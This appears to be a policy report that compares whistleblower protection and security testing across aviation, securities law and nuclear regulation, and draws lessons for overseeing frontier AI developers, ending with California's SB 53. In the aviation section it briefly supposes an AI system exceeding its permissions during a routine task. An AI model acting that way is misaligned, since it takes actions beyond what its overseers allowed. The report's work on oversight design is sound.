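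The FAA also relied on Boeing for much of the checking. About 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll acted on the agency's behalf, for example by approving designs. A government watchdog found in February 2021 that the FAA office supervising them had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60 of those employees. Joe Jacobsen, another former FAA engineer, estimates that six to eight experienced colleagues would have spotted the MCAS flaw if anyone had briefed them on the design, though nobody can test that now.

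In a late 2019 survey of FAA staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people don't report them. This fits Ganz and Koch's argument that people stay silent mainly because they expect no action, although the two survey questions were too different to compare directly.

### What followed the crashes

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The Justice Department found that the company had lied to the agency about MCAS. This is much stronger evidence that Boeing misled its regulator than any single whistleblower's account, but it does not show whether Boeing retaliated against the people who complained.

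The whistleblowers had a clearer effect on legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee credits five of them with shaping the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law gave the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers protection similar to AIR21's. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers set up confidential systems for reporting hazards.

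Richard Kucera's case came after the new protection took effect. He led a group at GE Aviation that inspected engines on the FAA's behalf, and he had found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine for Boeing. He says that in March 2021 the company threatened to dismiss him for endangering the schedule. He gave the committee a written "coaching plan" that mentions possible dismissal, which supports his account of the threat. GE's reasons remain in dispute because the plan describes his performance as the problem.

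Boeing said in response to the Senate report that it encouraged employees to raise concerns and protected them from retaliation, according to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*.

An expert panel ordered by the 2020 law examined how well this worked. The panel held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff and studied seven employee surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. The FAA published the findings in February 2024 in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

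Boeing had launched a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity. They preferred to raise concerns with their managers, who did not consistently enter them into the company's safety system. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA to make retaliation harder, but the panel found that the company could still punish the unit's members through pay and furlough rankings. Some members said their assignments were changed without their asking after they raised concerns.

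Because the panel interviewed people at every level, its evidence is more representative than the accounts of seven people who chose to come forward. However, the panel did not rule on individual cases, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The interviews are good evidence that fear of retaliation persisted five years after the crashes, but they can't show how often Boeing retaliated. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, as it announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*.

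### What AI oversight could borrow

Confidential reporting of near misses works well in aviation partly because so many flights resemble each other. Suppose a confusing chart misleads one crew in 10,000, and one in ten of those crews reports it. A million flights would produce about ten reports, enough for an analyst to suspect the chart rather than the pilots. A frontier AI developer trains only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last, so analysts may have nothing to compare an alarming test result with. Smaller failures, such as an AI system exceeding its permissions during a routine task, may be common enough to form a pattern, but to make it visible, companies would have to describe the failures in the same way and send their reports to the same place.

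NASA's analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics with more than 600 years of combined aviation experience. A new AI office would have to hire experts from a small field where companies pay far more than governments.

A similar scheme for AI would also need to give people a reason to report. Pilots have a reason to report their own mistakes because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so a regulator might instead promise leniency to a company whose staff promptly report an accidental breach.

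Near-miss reporting is of little use when the danger comes from a deliberate decision. If executives know that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, they would learn nothing new from an anonymous report. An employee who wanted to stop the release would have to go to a regulator with the power to intervene, and would need protection like AIR21's afterwards.

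## Finance: rewards for tips and a ban on silencing agreements

American securities law at first protected whistleblowers much as AIR21 does, and later added two measures that aviation lacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose tips lead to large penalties, and it can fine a company just for writing a contract that discourages such tips. Finance also has better statistics on whistleblowing than aviation, because fraud cases leave court files and financial accounts that economists can compare.

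### From protection to payment

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act lets employees of public companies complain to the Labor Department if they suffer retaliation for reporting fraud, under the same contributing-factor test as AIR21. It also requires companies' audit committees to set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting. But an employee who won a case recovered roughly what the employer had taken, and could have avoided the retaliation by not reporting the fraud.

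The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, added a reward for whistleblowers. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The award is 10–30% of the money collected, shared if several people helped.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer, though they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The awards come from a fund of penalties paid by companies and people who broke securities law, so taxpayers don't finance them, but a whistleblower gets nothing if the SEC can't collect. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with saving its staff a lot of time but paid no award because it had not yet collected any money.

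The SEC can pay more to someone who also used the company's internal channels, and less to someone who took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards because of delays in reporting. Without reductions for delay, a whistleblower might gain by letting a fraud grow, since a larger fraud can bring a larger penalty and so a larger award.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency awarded over $255 million to 47 people that year, including about $98 million to two of them. About 62% of the recipients were insiders. The total for fiscal 2025 was a little over $60 million. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, links that year's slowdown in enforcement to a 17% cut in SEC staff and new priorities under the Trump administration. Chance also matters, because the $98 million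 award accounts for about half of the difference between the two years. A potential whistleblower can't know how much the agency will pay or how hard it will pursue the case.

### Fining companies for the contract itself

Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers cited in their complaint, bans impeding reports to the SEC, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2024). The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone.

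Most other laws only let an employee argue, after speaking out, that a silencing agreement is invalid. This doesn't help employees the agreement has already deterred. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that employees stay silent because they don't know such agreements are unenforceable.

The SEC brought 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, more than twice as many as the year before and about a third of the 32 it had ever brought. The largest was against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million. The firm had signed settlements with hundreds of clients that let them answer questions from the SEC but not contact it on their own initiative.

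The investment adviser GQG Partners paid $500,000 for asking 12 job candidates to sign agreements that stopped them from volunteering confidential information to the government, and for making a former employee declare that they had not reported the firm. Seven public companies paid a total of more than $3 million over contracts that, among other things, made employees give up any right to a whistleblower award. The smallest of these fines was $19,500.

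By comparison, the SEC had brought only five cases for retaliation since the programme began. One likely reason is that retaliation is harder to prove, since it depends on a manager's motive, while a silencing agreement is in writing. The SEC enforced the rule in a record number of cases in 2024, but that is not evidence that more people came forward as a result. Sayidali and colleagues say that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because they work, and a fine of $19,500 probably won't stop a sizeable company from doing this.

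### Who brings fraud to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the problem.

The company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees exposed more because they come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to search for it.

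The 17% is far below the 40% of fraud that Ganz and Koch attribute to whistleblowers. Part of the reason may be that Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the process that exposed each fraud. For example, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. They also could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist, which would make 17% too low. All such figures omit undiscovered frauds.

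The study's main evidence for rewards comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, an 1863 federal law, private citizens can sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Health-care companies often bill the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for these rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

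Dyck and colleagues tested three other explanations. If rewards mainly attracted false accusations, health care should have had more frivolous lawsuits, but it had proportionally fewer. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely than other employees to expose fraud, which counts against the idea that people speak up more when the public's safety or money is at stake. Employees did expose more fraud in industries with fewer layers of management, but the gap between health care and other industries stayed about as large after accounting for this.

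These checks make it plausible that the rewards were the cause, but can't fully establish it. The researchers compared one industry with all the others, and had only 27 employee whistleblowers in total. Health-care workers may differ in some way the researchers didn't measure, such as a stronger sense of duty to the public.

The same study casts doubt on whether protection works without rewards. Employees exposed 18% of frauds before Sarbanes-Oxley and 13% afterwards. However, auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which would lower employees' share even if employees exposed just as many frauds as before. The later period was also short, and several other reforms took effect during it. The figures are therefore no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley encouraged employees to report fraud, but they are too weak to show that it failed.

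### Whether bigger rewards attract worse cases

Critics of rewards expect them to attract baseless claims and to tempt employees to bypass their employer. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested both predictions on 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012.

Dey and colleagues used three decisions by federal appeals courts, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, each of which raised potential rewards in one part of the country. In 2002, for example, the court held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint, which increased the sum that a whistleblower would receive a share of. The researchers compared changes in lawsuits in the affected districts with changes elsewhere over the same period. A nationwide trend, such as growing public anger about fraud, would affect both groups and so would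 not distort the result.

The affected districts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the percentage of cases it joined and the percentage that settled each rose by about 3%. If the higher rewards had mainly produced baseless claims, the department would probably have dropped cases sooner and joined fewer of them. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have reported the problem inside the company first.

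The study's design has two main weaknesses. Whistleblowers can often choose where to sue, so the decisions might only have moved lawsuits from one district to another, but the researchers found no drop elsewhere. The Justice Department might also have worked harder in districts where more money was at stake, but the researchers found much smaller changes in fraud cases that the department had started without a whistleblower. The study covers only three court decisions about one kind of fraud, and fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement even with rewards available.

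### What whistleblowers lose and what they can expect to gain

Dyck and colleagues studied 27 employee whistleblowers, ten of whom hid their identity. Of the 17 who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. People who expected even worse treatment presumably never came forward, so the sample probably understates the risk.

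Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample. Of the employees who had first complained internally, 37% said in their lawsuits that the company fired them, and only about a fifth reported no retaliation. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, so the researchers also used public records to track as many as 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company.

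The whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, lower as long as ten years after they sued. This estimate is rough because it uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so an engineer who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss.

The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20%). At $6,500 a year, $140,000 would cover more than 21 years of lost income. But that figure is an average. More than 80% of whistleblowers receive nothing, and the rest wait about four years for the money. Someone with a mortgage may care more about the likely outcome, which is no reward, than about the average.

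The sum of $140,000 is also small by the standards of frontier AI. It is about three months' income at the median pay that Ganz and Koch give for Anthropic's engineers. Dey and colleagues similarly conclude that, for senior managers in their sample, the expected reward may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

### Whether the threat of a tip prevents fraud

A company that fears whistleblowers may decide not to commit fraud. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde found that for at least two years after an employee's allegation, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced no allegation. The sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* by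 POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

Wilde's explanation, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may look at them more closely. These complaints all came before the SEC offered rewards, which suggests that whistleblowing can improve a company's conduct without rewards. But employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and its conduct might then have improved anyway, for example because it replaced the managers responsible. The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation or never reported it.

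Dodd-Frank is harder to study because it applied to every US public company at about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to identify one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that could reward people for reporting financial fraud at companies the state's pension fund had invested in. These companies already had reason to fear paid whistleblowers, so Dodd-Frank should have changed their behaviour less than other companies' behaviour.

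The probability of fraud fell by 12–22% at companies that had not been exposed to a state law, relative to those that had. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint, 17%, with an estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud, which would imply that Dodd-Frank prevented fraud at about 1.9% of large public companies.

Nobody can observe how much fraud occurs, so the study relies on the F-score. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, this measure uses financial statement data, such as a company's performance and how much outside financing it raises, to estimate how likely its accounts are to be misstated. A company could conceivably lower its score without becoming more honest. Companies owned by state pension funds may also have responded differently to Dodd-Frank's many other provisions.

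The size of the effect seems to depend on the method. Berger and Lee estimate that the state laws themselves reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, while an earlier dissertation by Lee put the reduction at 7%. The effect was larger where state law gave whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. Berger and Lee did not assess what the programme might cost companies, though they found no effect on auditors' fees.

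Whistleblowers may also help regulators once a fraud has occurred. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' allegations to all American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended with larger fines and longer prison sentences for executives. This may be because insiders supply better evidence, but employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The study can't fully separate the two explanations.

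### Why good tips can still fail

The best-known failure in finance was the SEC's handling of warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud for decades. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another investment firm, first warned the agency in 2000 that Madoff's reported returns were mathematically implausible. In 2005 he sent a longer memo listing warning signs. The SEC examined and investigated Madoff several times but did not uncover the fraud, which collapsed in December 2008 after Madoff confessed to his sons. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2009 that it had received more than enough detailed information to justify a thorough investigation.

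Markopolos had no job at Madoff's firm to lose, and he kept sending reports for years. The SEC's staff did not understand or properly test what he told them, and neither protection nor a reward would have fixed that. Ganz and Koch recommend in-house AI expertise, which would reduce the risk of a similar failure with a report about an AI model.

Rewards can attract a lot of weak tips, which makes the important ones harder to spot. The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The same two sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, which still left about 15,000 from everyone else. Lawyers, accountants and market specialists sort the tips before any investigation begins.

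The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. This penalty deters people from claiming credit for other people's cases but doesn't stop anyone from sending worthless tips. An AI agency would receive fewer reports from insiders than the SEC does, because far fewer people work at frontier developers. If it also paid members of the public for tips, it might have to sort through thousands of alarming chatbot conversations.

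A badly drafted definition can also leave an honest whistleblower unprotected. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management, but he had not told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report internally, but Somers had missed its deadline for complaining to the Labor Department.

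Under the ruling, an employee who reports only internally loses access to Dodd-Frank's stronger remedies, which include double back pay. Yet the SEC may pay more to people who report internally, and more than half of the employees in the False Claims Act lawsuits had told their company first. A law on AI could avoid this conflict by stating that an internal report qualifies an employee for its protections.

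### What would carry over to AI

These studies all concern fraud and related misconduct, which, unlike many dangers from AI, are illegal and usually leave records. The SEC's way of funding awards also requires a penalty. If an employee's warning persuades a company to delay a dangerous model, there may be no violation, no fine and no money for an award. Even where a law provides for fines, they may be too small to fund an attractive award. A hypothetical AI law with a $1 million fine and awards of up to 30% would offer at most $300,000, about half a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. Under the SEC's rules, it would offer nothing, because the penalty must exceed $1 million.

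A government could pay awards from its general budget instead. It would then have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that had not happened and might never have happened. Paying for every alarming report would encourage exaggeration, but if the government waited for proof of harm, the reward would come too late to encourage the reports that matter most. Rewards might still work for violations that are easier to prove, such as lying to a regulator about test results.

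Rule 21F-17 would be easier to copy. An official can read an exit agreement and see whether it forbids employees to contact the government, without understanding the company's models. The official also doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous, or wait for an employee to risk her career by testing whether the agreement is valid. The current rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so an AI version would have to name the agencies that employees may contact and cover dangers that break no law.

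## Nuclear power: protected staff and tested security under one regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, already has such a rule for the companies it licenses. One version, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.71.9 Employee protection*, bans any employment agreement that discourages staff from giving the NRC or their employer information about potential violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities", which could include dangers that break no rule.

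The NRC also decides how strong an attack each plant must withstand, and tests the plants with mock assaults. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency knew of no other federal regulator that ran such exercises at private sites. Nuclear power is therefore a rare industry in which one agency both receives insiders' reports and tests security.

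### Two ways to deal with retaliation

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, forbids employers from punishing staff for acts such as telling the employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refusing to take part in a practice after pointing out that it is illegal, and testifying before Congress. An employee who reports only to the employer is therefore protected, unlike Paul Somers under Dodd-Frank.

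Employees take their complaints to the Labor Department, as aviation workers do. According to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal statutes, they can sue in federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within a year and the delay is not their fault. They therefore don't have to sit through delays like the 29 months one aviation worker waited for an initial finding.

The NRC has its own rules against retaliation, based on section 211. If a company breaks them, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, fine the company, or issue an order changing, suspending or revoking its licence.

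The NRC rarely confirms retaliation quickly. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 found that 41% of the retaliation concerns at reactors included enough facts to support a reasonable inference that the employer had punished someone for raising a problem. By the end of April 2025, the agency had confirmed none of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed about a quarter of the cases that met the initial test, and employees had withdrawn their complaints in 83% of those closed cases.

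The NRC offers mediation before it investigates, and about half of mediated cases have historically settled. When a case settles, the NRC does not pursue its own investigation. This may suit an employee who wants a quick end to the dispute, but the NRC never finds out whether a manager punished someone for raising a safety problem.

### What allegations reveal about a workplace

The NRC's allegations programme takes reports from employees, contractors, members of the public and the companies themselves. It received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023. The agency substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, and between 18% and 26% in each of the previous four years. Some of the unsubstantiated allegations may have been true, because some reports are too vague to check.

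The NRC also wants each plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. If many workers at one plant go to the regulator, they may be afraid to speak to their managers, so the NRC compares the number of allegations at each site with the median. In 2024, the median was three allegations from on-site sources. A site with two reactors gets a closer look if it has more than nine, which is three times the median.

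Two sites exceeded their thresholds in 2024. Quad Cities in Illinois had 11 allegations, and Saint Lucie in Florida had 20, up from four the year before. Inspectors spoke to 179 people at Quad Cities and judged the environment adequate.

At Saint Lucie, the findings depended on which workers the NRC asked. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and concluded they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the company's own programme for reporting them. A safety culture specialist led a separate review of the operations department, with about 75 interviews. It found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command.

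The NRC checked the company's corrective actions that December. It returned in March 2025, interviewed 29 people and found no new problems. The NRC normally sends a formal letter when it concludes that a workplace has discouraged reporting and needs to change, but it sent none to any plant in 2024.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts reports from everyone outside the agency, shows that Saint Lucie's total fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Operators may have regained confidence in their managers, or they may have stopped expecting the regulator to help. The March 2025 interviews favour the first explanation, but they took place early in the period.

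A similar count could help an AI regulator notice when a company's staff no longer trust its internal channels. But the NRC publishes no such statistics for most smaller licensees, because an employer with few staff could more easily work out who had complained. An AI regulator might likewise have to publish only company-wide totals.

### The attacker a plant must be able to defeat

A security standard has to specify which attackers it covers, since no company can defend against everything. The NRC's standard is the "design basis threat", a description of the attack that plants must be able to defeat. It includes the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 review by the Government Accountability Office. The categories of attacker in RAND's security levels for AI have a similar purpose.

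Power plants must defend against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material must also be able to prevent its theft, which makes them a closer parallel to an AI company protecting its model weights.

The NRC made the threat more demanding in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics wanted the threat to include several separate, coordinated attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The NRC replied that a plant's private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, such as an attack from the air.

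This is a sensible limit on what a company must do, but it leaves a gap if nobody else takes responsibility for the rest. It also gives companies a reason to lobby the regulator to assume a weaker attacker. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian said that GAO's review had revealed inappropriate industry influence on the NRC's description of the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Congress had ordered the agency to consider 12 factors when revising that description, including large explosives and attackers with detailed knowledge of how a plant operates.

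### The test programme that its own staff saved

The NRC has regularly tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of the 57, the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stronger plant security for more than two decades.

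According to Lyman, the industry responded to these embarrassing results by pressing the NRC to end the programme, which it did in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent inside the agency that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. After senior managers refused to change their decision, the dissenters leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC reinstated the programme once the dispute became public.

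The people who received Orrik's dissent had the technical knowledge to understand it and the authority to act on it. But he was asking them to reverse their own decision, and they did so only under public pressure. An AI agency would need a similar channel for its own staff, but one that leads to someone who had no part in the disputed decision.

The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman says the agency was about to adopt the proposal when the September 2001 attacks made it politically unpopular. Before 2001, the NRC had tested each plant about once every eight years. In 2005 Congress required it to conduct security evaluations with force-on-force exercises at least once every three years and to limit conflicts of interest.

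### How a mock attack works

Inspectors start by touring the plant, studying its defences and playing out attacks on a model of the site. They look for weaknesses in how the guards protect a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. They then write attack scenarios with advice from active-duty special operations troops.

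The mock attackers rehearse for about two weeks while the plant prepares for the exercise. During this time, the company can challenge any part of a scenario it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. On the day, one group of guards protects the real plant while another fights the attackers with laser equipment and blank ammunition. The exercise counts as ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying or compromising a complete target set.

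In 2025 the NRC ran 33 security exercises during 18 inspections, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The NRC judged 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. In the marginal exercise, the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the mock attackers simulated the loss of part of it. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, an average of one a year.

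The recent failure rate is lower than in the 1990s, when 27 of 57 plants failed, which suggests that security has improved. Even Lyman, who estimates that about 5–10% of plants now fail each year, agrees. But the recent and older rates are not directly comparable, because the older one counts plants rather than exercises and the NRC has since changed the attackers, the scenarios and the threat.

The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance. This rating requires no further regulatory action once the plant has corrected the problem. That seems lenient for an exercise in which the guards failed to protect a whole target set. NRC staff argue that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort the results. When inspectors find a weakness, they stay at the plant until temporary measures are in place, according to the NRC (2013).

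NRC staff wrote in 2026, in background material for the agency's leaders, that the exercises also kept revealing weaknesses not readily visible in security plans, despite many earlier inspections. For example, the staff had watched guards' movements and advised plants on how guards could avoid shooting their colleagues.

### Who plays the attacker, and how much warning plants get

Lyman says the NRC supplied the mock attackers before 2001, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says plant operators used teams that often included their own guards, guards from other companies and state police.

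In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired the security company Wackenhut to provide a standard team of attackers for security exercises. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers could be testing guards from their own company. The NRC told POGO that year that it had ordered a clear separation between the attackers and the guards. The agency's inspector general later examined whether such controls made the exercises a credible test.

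Two teams now play the attackers in security tests at power plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both. Because the industry still manages the attackers, the NRC's control of the scenarios is an important safeguard.

Critics of the early tests also complained that plants learned of a test six to ten months in advance and that guards usually knew the attack scenarios. The NRC says plants need notice to protect people during the exercise and to bring in a second group of guards. These are good reasons, since an unannounced mock assault on armed guards could get someone killed.

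Even so, advance notice limits what a successful exercise can prove. The guards know a test is coming and have had time to train for it, so the result shows how well they can perform rather than how alert they are on an ordinary night. A failure is more informative, because the plant had time to prepare.

Testing an AI company's defences would be less dangerous than testing a nuclear plant's. Hired hackers could try to copy a set of dummy weights without warning the security staff, as long as a few senior people knew about the test and could stop it. An AI regulator could therefore require surprise tests more easily than the NRC can.

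### What the public gets to know

The NRC publishes the number of exercises and their results, but not which plants failed or how. It also keeps the schedule secret. Congress receives the details in a separate, non-public report. This secrecy withholds information that would help attackers, but it also prevents people living near a plant from finding out whether its guards failed.

Employees can partly make up for this secrecy. The NRC's allegations programme accepts reports about the exercises, so a guard could report that colleagues had learned when one would start. The report would go to an agency that already holds the plant's security plans. Staff at a frontier AI company would have a similar outlet if the body that tested its security also received whistleblower reports.

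Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. Even this long-established regulator relies on contractors for some of its cybersecurity expertise, and an AI regulator would need much more of that expertise.

### How the regulator weakened its own test

President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025. That July, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommended that the agency stop leading force-on-force exercises at operating plants.

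The NRC's staff proposed a more limited change in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Plants could write the detailed attack scenarios, but the NRC would choose the targets and approve the scenarios. A failed exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself. Together with earlier changes, the proposals would cut the hours spent directly on routine security inspections by about half.

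But King, the agency's top staff official, also wanted to return to two NRC-led exercises per inspection. The NRC had cut the number to one in January 2026, and King argued that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one kind of attack. If, hypothetically, a weakness showed up in 30% of exercises, one exercise would have a 30% chance of revealing it and two independent exercises would have a 51% chance.

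The commissioners who run the NRC rejected that part in April 2026. Their decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), keeps one NRC-led exercise per inspection, alongside one that the plant runs and the NRC observes, until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will only observe a single exercise run by the plant. Lyman says the staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

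The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the changes as a way to focus on the most important security issues after 25 years of experience. Plants must still meet the same requirement to defend themselves, and the commissioners told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

Such a decline may become harder to notice. King acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would have to change, because the NRC would no longer formally judge whether an exercise was effective. He also listed drawbacks, including a possible delay in discovering cybersecurity problems that plants don't find themselves.

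Lyman calls the move to observation "legally dubious" because the 2005 law says the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations. The agency could argue that it conducts an evaluation when it watches and assesses an exercise. But the same law requires the agency to limit conflicts of interest, and a plant that runs its own test has an interest in passing.

A statute that requires tests every three years can therefore still let a regulator weaken them. A law on AI security could reduce this risk by stating who designs the test, who plays the attacker and which results the regulator must publish.

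### What AI oversight lacks

Three features of nuclear regulation help turn a warning into action. NRC inspectors are stationed at the plants and check them daily, so they can look into a worker's concern without waiting for the company to invite them. The agency can suspend a plant's licence or order the plant to shut down, which gives the owner a strong reason to fix problems. The NRC also employs people who understand reactors and security well enough to question what the company tells them.

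Unlike nuclear operators, frontier AI developers in the United States don't need a federal licence to train or release a model, so the government has no licence to suspend. It also has no inspectors permanently stationed at their offices. The in-house experts whom Ganz and Koch recommend would still need the right to enter the company and the power to act on what they found.

Inspectors also need enough time and the right training. A new NRC procedure, *Security Operations* (2026), gives the inspectors stationed at each plant 16–24 hours a year to check security operations and equipment. Lyman objects that they are already overworked and lack specialist security training, while King expected them to need only a limited amount. An AI inspector who knew machine learning but little about computer security might have the same difficulty.

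The comparison with nuclear power has limits. The US oversight programme covers 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Each reactor stays in one place and changes slowly. Engineers know which equipment prevents a meltdown, so inspectors can list what the guards must protect. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and its staff may disagree about whether the new one is dangerous.

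There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so permanent inspectors would be relatively cheap. But a developer's model weights may be stored in several data centres at once, and a thief can copy them without removing anything. A fuel facility can discover a theft by measuring how much uranium it has left, whereas an AI company would have to find the theft in its access records.

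## State law: California's SB 53 and its alternatives

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't license frontier AI developers either. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to publish their own safety plans and on insiders to report when a company breaks them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

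### The duties a company can break

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

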